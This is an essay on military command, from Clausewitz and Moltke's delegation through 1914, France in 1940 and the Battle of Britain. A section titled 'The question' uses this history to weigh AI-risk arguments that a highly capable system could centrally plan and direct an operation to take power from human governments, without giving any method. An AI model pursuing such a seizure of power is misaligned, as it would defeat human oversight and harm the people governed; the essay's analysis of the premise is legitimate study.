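# Mission command, effects-based operations and the limits of centralized military planning

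## What command and control mean, and what is being asked

Command and control is the military term for how a commander decides what a force will do, gives it orders, and learns what happened. Armies have argued for two centuries about how much of that work a single headquarters can do. Some officers have wanted headquarters to prescribe how each unit carries out its task and to approve any departure from the plan. Others have wanted it to state the task and the reason for it, and leave the method to the officer on the spot. Prussian reformers took up the question after Napoleon beat their army in 1806, as did American officers after Vietnam. More recently, people outside the armed forces have asked whether a very capable machine could run a large, complicated operation from one point.

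### From headquarters to platoon

Much of the vocabulary comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian military theorist whose book *On War* appeared after his death. According to Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, the American Naval War College adopted it as a key text in 1976, the Air War College in 1978 and the Army War College in 1981. Clausewitz observed that a war consists of many separate fights. In a chapter that the blog A Place for Zinnias (2020) reproduces, he used "tactics" to mean arranging and conducting each fight, and "strategy" to mean combining the fights to serve the object of the war. Modern armies add an operational level between the two, at which a commander arranges a campaign or a major operation, such as a landing and the advance inland.

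The Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944 shows all the levels. The strategic decision was to defeat Germany in the west by invading occupied France. The operational plan was to land several corps on one stretch of coast and move them inland. Pegasus Archive, a website that transcribes British war diaries, has part of the plan for the eastern end, where a brigade of 1 Corps was to take Caen about twelve hours after the first troops landed. The corps had an open left flank, which German reserves could reach from the east, so the 6th Airborne Division had to deny the enemy the ground between two rivers, the Orne and the Dives. Within the division, the 5th Parachute Brigade had to seize the bridges over the Orne and the canal beside it, which linked the airborne troops to the beaches. Under the brigade's plan, six platoons of perhaps thirty soldiers each would go first, landing in gliders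 beside the bridges and capturing them intact.

Each unit's task serves the task of the unit above it. A platoon takes a bridge so that its brigade can hold the crossings, and the brigade holds them so that its division can guard a flank while the corps advances on a city.

The planning was very thorough. Normandy War Guide's *5 Parachute Brigade*, a transcript of the brigade's own account, shows that the planners had no doubt they could capture the bridges but worried because the Germans had prepared both for demolition. The notes in Normandy War Guide's *6 Airborne Div* show that the rest of the plan followed almost by deduction. To stop the Germans blowing up the bridges, the attackers needed speed and surprise, so gliders had to land very close. Because the trenches, wire and pillboxes were mostly west of the canal, the best place to land was between the canal and the river. That strip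 had room for only six gliders, so everyone else would have to come by parachute, and they would have to hurry because the planners expected a counter-attack in about an hour.

Frequent air photographs allowed the staff to watch the garrison clear its fields of fire, removing a hut early in May and a cottage two weeks before the landing. The glider platoons rehearsed on a similar pair of bridges near Exeter and, according to Normandy War Guide, practised "all possible contingencies". A parachute battalion stood ready to take both bridges alone if the glider attack failed.

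On the night, five of the six gliders landed where planned. The sixth landed some five miles to the east, near the wrong river, according to Normandy War Guide. The other platoons surprised the garrison and took both bridges intact. The brigade's war diary, transcribed by Pegasus Archive, records that a small command post landed nearby at about the same time, but the main brigade headquarters did not land until one o'clock, and the division's advance headquarters was not due until three. The men at the bridges had to make any adjustments for the missing glider themselves. The planners had expected a counter-attack after one hour, but none had come in strength when the relieving battalion arrived shortly after half past two. The battalion had brought boats in case the bridges were gone. It threw them away and used "the simplest of the plans", in the words of a battalion account at Normandy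 War Guide.

### Planning from the centre and directing from the centre

People arguing about war often fail to distinguish centralized planning from centralized execution. Under centralized planning, one headquarters chooses the objectives, forces and timings before the operation starts. Under centralized execution, that headquarters keeps making the decisions once the operation is under way, and units wait for its orders. The bridges episode involved a great deal of centralized planning but almost no centralized execution.

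Armies combine them in this way quite often, including the German army, which is the best known for delegating. An article in NDU Press (2020) on the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940 describes how Heinz Guderian's armoured corps planned and rehearsed the crossing at length before the campaign. When the corps reached the river, Guderian's chief of staff issued a detailed order to co-ordinate the crossing. The article's larger point is that planning and action alternate, with a plan setting units moving and their achievements determining what headquarters can sensibly plan next.

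*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, recommends, as a rule of thumb, tighter control for operations that need many units to act together within a short time, such as breaches (opening a lane through obstacles under fire), river crossings and air assaults. A pursuit, or an advance to find the enemy, needs much less control, and detailed co-ordination there can make a force miss opportunities. The same operation may need both approaches. In an air assault, the flight and landing require exact timing, while the ground fighting that follows requires less. The attack on the Orne bridges fits this pattern fairly well.

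A successful central plan is therefore weak evidence for central direction, and a failure of central direction is weak evidence against planning. Much of the history in later sections depends on whether a given army was attempting central planning or central direction.

### Mission command, detailed command and commander's intent

Mission command means giving subordinates a task and its purpose and leaving them to decide how to carry it out. The U.S. Army defines it as a way of exercising command and control that gives subordinates the power to decide, and decentralizes execution, as is "appropriate to the situation", which leaves room for the tighter control that a river crossing needs. In 2012 the Army dropped "command and control" from its doctrine and used "mission command" for the philosophy, the staff function and the equipment together. The Army later said this caused confusion, and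 in 2019 it brought back "command and control".

In detailed command, the opposite practice, headquarters prescribes how a task is done and must approve any departure from the plan. Christopher Wilbeck, an American major, pointed out in *Command in the Objective Force*, a staff-college monograph of 2002–03, that both terms describe tendencies. He described a spectrum from "mindless automatons" under one headquarters to a swarm with no authority over it, and placed nearly all real armies somewhere in between.

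The commander's intent keeps an army that delegates decisions from becoming the swarm. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. It becomes useful when the plan no longer fits events, because a subordinate who knows the purpose of his task can find another way to achieve that purpose when the task no longer serves it. The U.S. Army wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded in Burma in the Second World War, let his staff write his orders but drafted the intention himself.

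Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864, which the Army reprints as a model, shows how little such an order can contain. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, advance as far into enemy country as he could, and damage the South's resources for war. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," he wrote, and he asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman did so within days. He understood how his campaign served Grant's larger plan, and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

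A 1907 article by Clemens Spohn in a German military journal, which Tactical Notebook has published in translation, gives the clearest example of the same order written with and without instructions on how to carry it out. A regiment is attacking with two battalions forward and a third behind, and its colonel sees a threat on the left. In the version Spohn prefers, the colonel says, "The Third Battalion will cover the regiment's left flank." In the detailed version, he tells the battalion to occupy Cherry Hill and cover the left flank.

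The second order stops working once the regiment advances, although it looks more helpful. Spohn grants that the hill may be the right place when the colonel speaks, and that the battalion's major might have chosen it himself. After the advance, the hill no longer protects anything, and the major cannot both hold it and cover the flank as ordered. The colonel has to notice this and send a new order, which the first version would have made unnecessary. In an earlier instalment, Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, Spohn advises officers to write every order as if the messenger carrying a correction will never arrive.

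Spohn's case is stronger than the usual complaint that headquarters is ignorant, since the colonel in the example knows the ground perfectly well. The detailed order fails because it prescribes a method while the situation is still changing, and because corrections take time. It is fair to ask how much of this argument would hold if corrections arrived instantly, though Spohn had no reason to.

Ninety years later the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), which the Corps still lists as current, put the choice in more general terms. Its chapter *Command and Control Theory* opens with the historian Martin van Creveld's claim that an organization with too little information for its task can only process more information or redesign itself and the task to need less. The manual treats detailed command as an attempt to process more and mission command as an attempt to need less. It describes detailed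 command as slow, because reports must go up to the top and orders must come back down, and says it breaks down when communications are cut. It accepts that detailed command suits procedural and technical tasks, and it lists landing tables and supply schedules among the things planners can calculate.

### Friction and uncertainty

The reasoning behind the second choice goes back to Clausewitz's idea of friction, his word for what separates war as planned from war as fought. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War*. He compares the general to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey by post-horse before night, an easy four or five leagues on a good road. But the next station has no horses, or bad ones, then come hills and poor roads in the dark, and after a series of mishaps, none of them serious alone, he is glad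 of any miserable lodging.

Mishaps multiply in an army because it is made of people. A battalion looks like one piece on paper, but any of its men, even the least important, can cause a delay. Weather can also interfere. Fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment, and stops a report from reaching the general, while rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight. Unlike friction in a machine, which can be traced to a few points, friction in war is everywhere and always in contact with chance. Clausewitz compares action in war to walking in water. He compares a sound theorist to a swimming teacher who drills pupils on land in strokes they will need later, which look absurd to anyone who forgets they are meant for water.

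In his chapter on friction, Clausewitz recommends experience and a strong will, but warns that an iron will wears down the army as it crushes obstacles. He says a general must understand friction so that he does not demand a precision it makes impossible. Clausewitz did not conclude from this that generals should delegate, and it was later Prussians, above all Helmuth von Moltke, who developed a system of delegation.

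Uncertainty is a separate problem from friction, and it would mislead a commander even if his orders were carried out perfectly. In a passage that the U.S. Army quotes, Clausewitz writes that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a fog, and that the commander works in a medium he cannot see. The Marines add that information degrades as it is passed along. An officer who sees an event himself has some sense of how far to trust what he saw. His superior, reading the report, lacks that sense, and a polished display can make a doubtful report look reliable. Some of the uncertainty also comes from the enemy. War is a duel on a large scale, as Clausewitz put it, so the other side is also planning, and it benefits from being hard to predict.

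### The question

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rest on the premise that a sufficiently intelligent system could plan and direct a very complex operation, such as taking power from human governments, and keep its many parts working to a single plan. Such a system would be a single strategic intelligence, meaning one decision-maker, human or machine, that plans a whole operation and directs its parts. Critics reply that the history of war is the longest record we have of people trying to run complex operations against opposition, and that it shows no central command can do this, however clever the people in it.

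The U.S. Army comes close to the critics' position. It holds that war is not a mechanical process that "machines, calculations, or processes" can precisely control. Some of the reasons in its manual concern the limits of people. No single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision, and no one can keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires. The Marines' rule that one commander can effectively direct between three and seven subordinates also concerns the limits of people. Other reasons concern war itself, such as that the enemy adapts and that reports describe a moment already past. These do not obviously depend on who sits at headquarters. The Marines also declared in 1996 that judgment lay beyond any AI then in existence. That was true of the expert systems of the day, but it does not settle what later machines can do.

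Soldiers have noticed that the balance between detailed command and mission command can shift without any change in human nature. Wilbeck argued that detailed command prevailed while armies were small enough for one man to see the whole field, and lost ground as weapons forced armies to spread out. He thought networked sensors and fast communications might restore the commander's view of the field. He still expected mission command to serve most of the force most of the time, but he thought a commander with a good enough picture should direct in detail in some cases, chiefly those needing very close synchronization or a very rapid change of plan.

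If that reasoning holds for a human general with better instruments, it might hold more strongly for a machine, or poor instruments might never have been the main obstacle. Military history cannot directly settle which is right, because every headquarters in it was staffed by people with limited attention and speed. It is good evidence about what defeats such headquarters, but whether the same things would defeat a far more capable one has to be argued separately for each reason armies have given for delegating.

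## Moltke and the Prussian practice of delegation, 1806–1914

Prussia's interest in delegation followed its defeat by a French army whose generals already practised it. On 14 October 1806 Napoleon beat one Prussian force at Jena while his marshal Davout beat another at nearby Auerstedt. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) reproduces the historian Robert Citino's account of Jena. Marshal Lannes had seized a foothold across the river Saale the night before, on his own initiative. In the morning Marshal Ney pushed into the French line without orders and got so far ahead that neighbouring units had to fight their way up to relieve him. A fresh Prussian division then arrived that might have prevented the defeat, but it halted within range of the French skirmishers and formed line as if on a parade ground. *Deutschland und der Westen* (Goertemaker, 2016) likewise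 describes Prussian strategy as frozen in its own immobility.

The reformers who rebuilt the army, led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, created the General Staff, a corps of trained officers who planned operations and advised commanders. They did so partly because armies had grown. Frederick the Great had usually fought with 20,000 to 37,000 men and could direct them from a hill. Napoleonic armies were far larger and had to march on several roads at once to move and feed themselves.

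Delegation did not follow directly from these reforms. The infantry regulations of 1812 warned that a skirmisher was mostly on his own and needed judgment, but those of 1847, nearly twice as long, went back to prescribing mechanical forms. The historian David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* dates the beginning of delegation to an order of December 1858 by Prince William, the regent, who had put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganizing the army. The order told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. Its reasons concerned training and morale more than battle: interference killed the love of service, kept juniors from learning independence, and left the superior stuck in the habits of his previous post.

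Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander whom Roon had once tutored, embraced the order. He wrote of a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Stahel cautions that this freedom seems large mainly in comparison with the rigid system it replaced. Training and tradition still limited the actions a Prussian officer would consider.

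### What Moltke wrote

Helmuth von Moltke ran the General Staff from 1857 to 1888. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) credits him as the first military leader to recognize that one commander in a central position could no longer direct an army in battle. That may be generous, since the reformers of 1806 had faced the same problem, but Moltke did turn the idea into instructions.

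The main text is the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, which covered divisions, corps and field armies (several corps under one general). Junior staff officers drafted it, and Moltke heavily edited the chapters on general principles and on command. It advises commanders to "order no more than is absolutely necessary" and not to plan beyond the situations they can foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be. Each level below adds the precision it finds necessary and leaves the last details to spoken orders, so every officer keeps some freedom within his own authority.

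Much like the U.S. Marines in 1996, the manual argues that reports lose reliability on the way up and that decisions can reach the troops too late. It adds that danger and exhaustion distort the initial reports from officers at the front. It therefore considers it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when nobody could give them. It also says that, as a rule, an officer is most useful when he carries out his superior's will, and it obliges him to report and to restore contact when he loses it. The army reprinted the manual with small changes in 1885 and 1910.

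Two years later, in the essay "On Strategy", Moltke wrote his best-known sentence. In the translation by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, reproduced on the quotations website WIST, he wrote that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. He reasoned that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that no human acumen can see past it. A commander can therefore plan the approach to the first big battle, but what he should do afterwards depends on its result.

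Moltke's delegation left room for detailed planning. In *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, he describes train and march tables that gave every body of troops the place, day and hour of departure, the length of the journey, the refreshment stops and the station where they got off. Once war came, the staff needed only the king's signature. The order to mobilize went out on the night of 16 July 1870, and fourteen days later 300,000 men stood on the Rhine or beyond it. The French had no such tables. Their regiments left for the frontier without their reservists, who piled up in the depots because nobody there knew where the regiments were, and their staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France.

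Moltke fixed much less for the campaign itself. He wanted to attack the French wherever he found them, with superior numbers, drive them north away from the rich southern provinces, and reach Paris. He left the means to be decided on the spot, and says that he arranged only the advance to the frontier in every detail. He could plan the advance so closely because its timetables concerned his own trains on his own railways, with no enemy to interfere, while everything after the frontier depended partly on the French. In the same book he calls it a delusion to think that anyone can plan a campaign far ahead and carry it out exactly.

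The familiar version, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", omits most of Moltke's original statement. O'Toole (2012), in *There's an old saying*, found an English rendering from January 1891 that still had the words about certainty and the enemy's main force. It added that only "uninitiated civilians" see a campaign as the execution of an original plan settled in every detail. Later versions drop the qualifications and often change "plan of operations" to "battle plan". People now use the sentence to argue against detailed planning, although Moltke himself planned in detail on a scale that few armies of his time could match.

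### Bohemia and France

The war against Austria in 1866 was the first large test of the method. *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* (Sonnenberger, 2014) quotes Moltke's directive of 22 June to the Second Army for the invasion of Bohemia. Once they faced the enemy, army commanders were to use their troops at their own discretion, as the situation required, while taking account of the neighbouring armies. The Prussian armies crossed into Bohemia by separate routes and came together on 3 July at Königgrätz, where the Second Army's arrival on the Austrian flank decided the battle.

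In the campaigns of 1866 and 1870, the first unit to meet the enemy held him in front and trusted its neighbours to march towards the sound of the guns and strike his flanks. This required little direction from headquarters, because every commander within earshot could tell where he was needed. It also let any subordinate who started a fight commit the whole army to it, as happened twice on 6 August 1870.

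On the day of the battle of Wörth, in Alsace, the Crown Prince of Prussia had meant to rest his Third Army and attack later. Early that morning, the commander of a single brigade decided to seize a crossing over the river Sauer. His men waded over, found a large French force on the slopes beyond, and broke off after half an hour. By then the artillery had joined in, and a Bavarian corps that had orders to advance at the sound of cannon fire did so. Another corps became engaged on the other flank, and General von Kirchbach, between them, attacked to keep the French from turning on either. The Crown Prince sent word to do nothing that would bring on a battle. Kirchbach judged that he could no longer stop without disadvantage and continued on his own responsibility. The Bavarians obeyed the same order and withdrew just when his frontal attack most needed help on the flank.

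The Germans won when the Bavarians and other troops came up in the afternoon, but they lost 489 officers and 10,000 men. Because headquarters had not intended a battle, the cavalry division that should have pursued the beaten French was still in its quarters and arrived at nine in the evening. Moltke does not name the brigade commander in his account. Archibald Forbes, who revised the English translation, explains in a note that Moltke usually left out the name of an officer he was criticizing.

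Wörth is a difficult case for both sides of the argument about delegation. Kirchbach's decision was reasonable given what he knew, and so was the Bavarians' obedience. The trouble came from the two happening together, because an army cannot count on either response when some commanders treat an order as binding and others treat it as advice.

On the same day, at Spicheren near Saarbrücken, General von Kameke mistook a French corps for a rearguard and ordered an immediate attack on a very strong position. At about noon he had one brigade there. Moltke says the attack would certainly have waited for the rest of the division if anyone had known the enemy's strength. Other generals hurried troops to the fighting, two of them before receiving any order, and the Germans won again. Napoleon III could have gathered five corps in the area, or at least sent four divisions to help, but he did neither.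 The German generals' initiative succeeded partly because the French did so little to punish it, so 1870 is weaker evidence for delegation than its admirers have supposed.

Headquarters had a larger complaint against General von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army. He was to cross the Saar on the right of the Second Army and attack the French flank and rear while the Second Army held them in front. Instead he moved straight towards Spicheren, blocking roads reserved for the Second Army and cutting its leading troops off from its main body. Sonnenberger judges that this ruined the plan to surround the French close to the border. Moltke is milder in his own history. He writes that the supreme command had not intended the move, and explains that Steinmetz's men had to give up their quarters to the Second Army when the villages to the north were already full.

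Moltke responded by restricting his commanders' freedom. He assigned roads to each army and let only a royal order change them, and he replaced general directives with direct orders, some sent straight to the corps. Steinmetz tried to preserve his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. The Third Army, whose commander had given less trouble, kept its latitude throughout. When the pursuit began after the battles around Metz, Moltke restored the others' freedom. In its later study of the campaign, the General Staff defended the direct orders as necessary to co-ordinate the armies' movements, and insisted that commanders should keep their latitude in carrying them out. Moltke, now the man most closely associated with delegation, thus varied how much he delegated from one general to another and from one week to the next.

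### A disputed word

During these campaigns nobody called this practice *Auftragstaktik*, the German word that English-speaking armies usually translate as mission command. The word combines *Auftrag*, a task with its purpose, and *Taktik*, though it describes a way of leading more than a tactic. Stahel dates its first appearance to the 1890s, alongside rival terms such as *Auftragsverfahren*, while Sonnenberger finds it only from 1906.

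The idea met serious opposition from officers whom colleagues called "normal-tacticians", among them Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski. They wanted binding standard formations and firm control of fire, with individual judgment allowed only within those limits. They feared that an attack would not bring enough men and rifles to bear if each junior officer arranged his own part of it. Under the infantry regulations of 1888, however, a battalion commander was to fight by assigning missions to his companies and to step in only when an obvious mistake threatened to take the battle in an unintended direction. In his foreword, Emperor William II threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately allowed.

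The regulations of 1906, issued after German officers had studied the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars, went further. Under them, a subordinate had a duty to depart from an order when events had overtaken it or its author could not have known the circumstances. He then had to report that he had done so and take full responsibility. Leaders were to remember that failing to act was worse than choosing the wrong action. The regulations also warned against arbitrary decisions and against officers who disobeyed because they thought they knew better. Readers can find support in them for very different practices, depending on which sentence they stress.

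Historians disagree about the origins and meaning of Auftragstaktik, the German term usually translated as mission command. Citino writes of a tradition running unbroken from the seventeenth century to 1945. Stephan Leistenschneider, who first traced the debates in scholarly detail in a 2001 study, found no such natural growth and wrote of a "battle" over the term. Antulio Echevarria complained that military writers had greatly abused it, some treating it as the key to German success and others denying that it had any official existence. Marco Sigg, who followed the practice from 1869 to 1945, called the state of the literature "interpretation anarchy" and concluded that the principle depended too much on circumstances for one definition to fit all operations. Stahel, who reports these disagreements, rejects the idea of a golden age in which German officers shared one understanding and acted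 on it. He notes that General von Goeben still had to tell his subordinate generals to act independently on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870.

The sceptics have the stronger case, at least against the claim that there was one settled doctrine. The texts of 1858, 1869, 1888 and 1906 all favour leaving the method to the subordinate, but they do not specify how far he may go against an order, a point on which the generals of 1870 had disagreed in practice.

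### August and September 1914

By 1914 Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth, was chief of the General Staff and in effect commanded the army for the Emperor. His war plan, adapted from that of his predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, began with a deployment by rail. In 312 hours about eleven thousand trains carried 2.1 million men to their assembly areas, smoothly and on schedule. Three armies on the right wing, under Generals von Kluck, von Bülow and von Hausen, were then to wheel through Belgium into northern France and envelop the French.

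In 1866 and 1870 the armies aimed at the enemy's forces and could adjust to wherever they found them. The Schlieffen plan set a route and a tight schedule, which required the armies to advance as one connected front. Sonnenberger finds no sign that German officers discussed what this meant for command, and the manuals did not change to allow for it. Schlieffen had imagined a commander at a central desk directing armies by telephone, but the German army never gave priority to the equipment this would have needed. The 1910 manual even relieved units in battle of responsibility for passing information upwards, and required higher headquarters to send liaison officers to fetch it.

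From 17 August the younger Moltke's headquarters was at Koblenz, 250 kilometres from the right wing. He stayed there partly to keep the Emperor, whose amateurism worried him, away from the conduct of operations. His communications with the armies in Belgium and France were poor, as they had already been at Liège. The corps attacking the Belgian forts there had no communications detachment, and neither Bülow nor Moltke could tell how the fight was going. But both men understood that the gap at Liège had to be opened, and Bülow could judge how. With Moltke's consent he took charge, stopped the costly assaults, and waited for siege guns, which reduced the forts within days.

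There was no such agreement across the right wing as a whole. On 17 August Moltke put Kluck's army under Bülow, apparently without discussing his reasons with either general. He could not do the same with Hausen, a Saxon senior to Bülow, so Hausen and Bülow had to co-operate by agreement. Kluck believed that his army existed to outflank the whole Allied line. Bülow wanted the armies to support each other, and for 23 August he planned to hold the French Fifth Army in front while Kluck and Hausen closed on its sides. Sonnenberger lists seven decisions that shaped the campaign, and three of them, between 22 and 27 August, were choices between helping a neighbour in battle and continuing the wide turning movement. Each general chose according to his own reading of the plan, and Kluck resented Bülow's orders to his corps.

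The German advance ended at the Marne, east of Paris. The French attacked Kluck's right flank, and a gap opened between his army and Bülow's. Moltke sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to the front with authority to co-ordinate a withdrawal if necessary. On the evening of 8 September, while Hentsch was at Bülow's headquarters, news arrived that the French had broken through one of Bülow's corps. Bülow at once ordered three corps back fifteen to twenty kilometres without consulting Kluck, and this forced the general retreat. This is the historian Holger Herwig's account. In his memoirs, Kluck also treats Bülow's withdrawal as decisive, though he had an interest in doing so.

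Historians disagree about how much information Moltke had. Citino describes him as an early victim of information overload, with more paper on his desk than he could read. Herwig thinks he had too little information and no shared picture of the situation. Both may be right, since a commander can receive more reports than he can absorb and still not know where his armies are.

Neither central planning nor delegation alone explains the failure. The centrally planned deployment succeeded, as it had in 1870. The schedule failed where it extended past the first battles, which the elder Moltke had warned against, and it needed central direction that the headquarters at Koblenz could not supply. Delegation had worked at Liège but failed once two army commanders read the purpose of the campaign differently and had little obligation to keep anyone informed. Sonnenberger puts much of the blame on preparation,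 arguing that the army had a culture of initiative but had never made the operational approach clear or built a working command structure.

The elder Moltke had faced a similar problem with Steinmetz, but he had only three armies, and his headquarters was close enough to the fighting to correct a general within days. His nephew had seven armies in the west and another in East Prussia, and his corrections arrived late or without explanation. Better communications would have helped him find out what Kluck and Bülow were doing, but would not by themselves have settled which of the two had understood the plan. Even a better-run headquarters might not have won, because command was only one of several reasons the campaign failed.

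## Detailed control from 1918 to Vietnam

Trench warfare made the younger Moltke's problem worse and extended it to the smallest units. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, a German staff officer, calculated that during a battle a report or order took eight to ten hours to travel in either direction between a division's headquarters and its front line, by which time it was useless. According to Sonnenberger, the German high command responded in the winter of 1916–17 by allowing the battalion commander at the front to give up his forward positions, to counter-attack without asking, and to call up other battalions behind him. Reinforcements came under his orders even when their own commander outranked him, and his regimental commander's job was mainly to send him what he needed.

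The French and British responded to the same conditions by centralizing. Their staffs wrote longer and more complicated artillery plans, which the infantry had to follow. The fighting of 1918 did not settle which method was better. In the German spring offensives, assault troops were free to press on wherever they broke through, and they took a great deal of ground. But they took it where they happened to succeed, so much of it had no value to the campaign, and the army had to spread its men out to hold it. The Allies won the war a few months later.

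### France in May 1940

France kept the centralized method and refined it into a doctrine called the methodical battle. According to Small Wars Journal, units moved on strict timetables between phase lines, where they halted until the next stage. Attackers advanced in short bounds behind their artillery. Defenders held a continuous front and sealed off any breakthrough before counter-attacking.

The historian Kevin Passmore (2026), in *Au contact*, traces much of this to Philippe Pétain, who took over the French army in 1917 after failed offensives and mutinies. Pétain admired the management theories of Henri Fayol and Frederick Taylor, in which orders pass down to workers who each perform one limited task automatically. He also doubted his troops, and these doubts became more pressing when France cut military service to one year. In 1925, five of the eight senior corps commanders the army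 consulted thought reserve sergeants could not lead even a small light-machine-gun team. The planners of the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German frontier, preferred huge forts to scattered blockhouses partly because officers could always watch their men in a fort.

The Germans crossed the Meuse on 12 and 13 May 1940. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, troops under Erwin Rommel were across at Houx before midnight on the 12th. General Martin, who commanded the French corps there, heard nothing until seven the next morning, and General Corap, his superior, did not learn how serious the situation was until the evening. At Sedan, farther south, General Lafontaine was directing his division from about eight kilometres behind the town, and General Huntziger his army from about forty-five. The methodical battle required headquarters to make the important decisions,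 and they were doing so with news that was many hours old.

German generals led from much closer to the front, and two of them repeatedly ignored their orders. On 14 May Guderian turned west before his bridgehead at Sedan was secure, without approval from his superior, General von Kleist. The next day Kleist told him to halt, but Guderian carried on. When Kleist confronted him in person on the 17th, Guderian asked to leave his post. Kleist agreed but had to reinstate him within hours, and ordered him to keep his command post where it was and send only strong reconnaissance units forward. Guderian went forward himself and kept in touch with his command post by cable, so that German signals intelligence could not find out how far he had gone. Rommel had orders to clear the east bank of the Meuse but crossed the river on his own initiative. He was told to secure the bridgehead but drove 120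 kilometres into the French rear and lost contact with his superiors.

Both men did more than use the latitude that mission command allows. According to Passmore, Marco Sigg argues that what people later called Auftragstaktik often covered the disobedience of generals like these in a power struggle with the high command. Sonnenberger accepts that Rommel's independence was extreme, but notes that the army tolerated such behaviour within limits and saw his success as justifying it.

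German practice also varied along the front. Opposite the Maginot Line, General Geyr von Schweppenburg complained that he could not act independently, as his mission demanded, because the high command had not told him its plans. He did not know whether to prepare an attack or expect one. The French were less rigid than their reputation suggests. Their 1936 regulations recommended "sudden and brutal action" against an enemy who had not yet dug in. In December 1939 a Lieutenant Guilbert planned an ambush in the Vosges mountains, but the German patrol came from an unexpected direction and ran into a group under one of his sergeants. The sergeant's men fought the patrol, captured an officer, and withdrew in good order.

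Other causes of the French defeat had little to do with how closely generals controlled their troops. Doughty finds in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* that each side had about 2,400 tanks on the western front, and that the French failed to mass theirs because they had not understood what mechanized forces could do. The Allied commander-in-chief had also committed his available reserves to an advance into Belgium and the Netherlands, so he had none left to close a gap at Sedan. Giving French captains more freedom would not have fixed that plan. But the slow, centralized system probably helped turn a breach into a collapse, because by the time a general had decided how to seal the gap, the Germans had moved past it.

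### The air over Britain

That summer the Royal Air Force (RAF) defended Britain with a system more centralized than anything the French army had tried. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, had too few fighters to patrol the whole coast all day, so he needed to know where a raid was heading in time to put a few squadrons in front of it. According to the RAF Benevolent Fund, fighters took off only when someone had identified German aircraft close by, which saved aircraft and let pilots rest.

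The Chain Home radar stations along the coast gave the first warning of aircraft approaching over the sea, and a second set of stations watched for those flying low. Operators could estimate the number of aircraft only very roughly. RAF100 Schools' *The Battle of Britain and Radar* mentions that they sometimes picked up flocks of birds, which they could usually identify by their speed. A single station could not fix a raid's position accurately. According to *What was the Filter Room?*, the RAF therefore spaced the stations so that at least two could detect any incoming aircraft, and its scientists realized that comparing the stations' reports would help remove the errors.

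The comparison took place in the Filter Room at Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters north of London. According to Bentley Priory Museum, plotters received the stations' reports and marked each raid on a large map with coloured counters. Officers and scientists in the room discarded what looked wrong and settled on a single track for each raid. They passed that track to the operations rooms, which never had to deal with the raw reports. Radar faced only out to sea, so the Observer Corps followed the bombers once they crossed the coast. According to the RAF's *Battle of Britain*, the Corps had 30,000 people, mostly civilian volunteers, in a thousand posts, and their reports also went to headquarters for checking.

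Dowding left the direction of the fighters to his subordinates. IWM's *Ops Block Largeprint* (2020) explains that the RAF divided Britain into groups and the groups into sectors, each with an airfield whose operations room controlled its own aircraft. A group commander chose which squadrons to send against which raid, and a sector controller then guided them by radio towards the enemy. RAFFCA's *The 75th Anniversary Of The Battle Of Britain* says these controllers directed the battle from minute to minute. A controller on the ground knew better than any pilot where the raid was, but he could not see the fight. When the pilots sighted the bombers, their leader in the air took over and decided how to attack.

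Haynes, a popular publisher, puts interception rates at over 90 per cent on many occasions by the end of the battle, compared with a typical 30 per cent in France, where the RAF had no such system. These figures are best treated as rough. In his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1946), Dowding called the situation "critical in the extreme" and wrote that most of his squadrons had sunk to the level of training units, fit only to attack unescorted bombers. Accurate control could put a squadron in the right place but could not make up for lost pilots.

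The system also had a few vital points, and the Germans bombed several of them, including sector operations rooms. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, doubted on 15 August that attacking radar sites was worthwhile, because none of those hit so far had gone out of action. More persistent attacks might have done much more damage.

Darkness was a greater problem. According to another Fighter Command despatch in The Gazette, radar and observers could locate a raid well enough for interception by day, when pilots could search for themselves, but not precisely enough to bring a fighter up to a bomber at night. That required a new kind of ground radar, with which a controller could direct a single fighter carrying its own radar.

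### Hitler and Stalin

When the German army attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, it still had a manual under which commanders were to give subordinates freedom of action as long as this did not endanger the commander's intent. A commander could also break off a fight he could not win. On 16 December, with the Red Army counter-attacking, Hitler forbade all withdrawals and threatened anyone who disobeyed with a court martial. Three days later he took direct command of the army. Guderian reported that he would file the order against withdrawal and not pass it on. He then asked Hitler in person for permission to interpret it flexibly, and Hitler dismissed him.

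The order had much worse consequences for General Hans von Sponeck. He was holding the eastern end of Crimea with one division when Soviet troops began landing there on 26 December. He asked twice to pull back to a narrow neck of land, and his army commander, Erich von Manstein, refused both times. On the 29th, after several more Soviet divisions landed behind him, he withdrew without permission and reported it. Manstein's order to stop never reached him. A court under Göring sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to imprisonment, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had him killed in 1944. Sonnenberger, a German officer, considers the withdrawal entirely reasonable.

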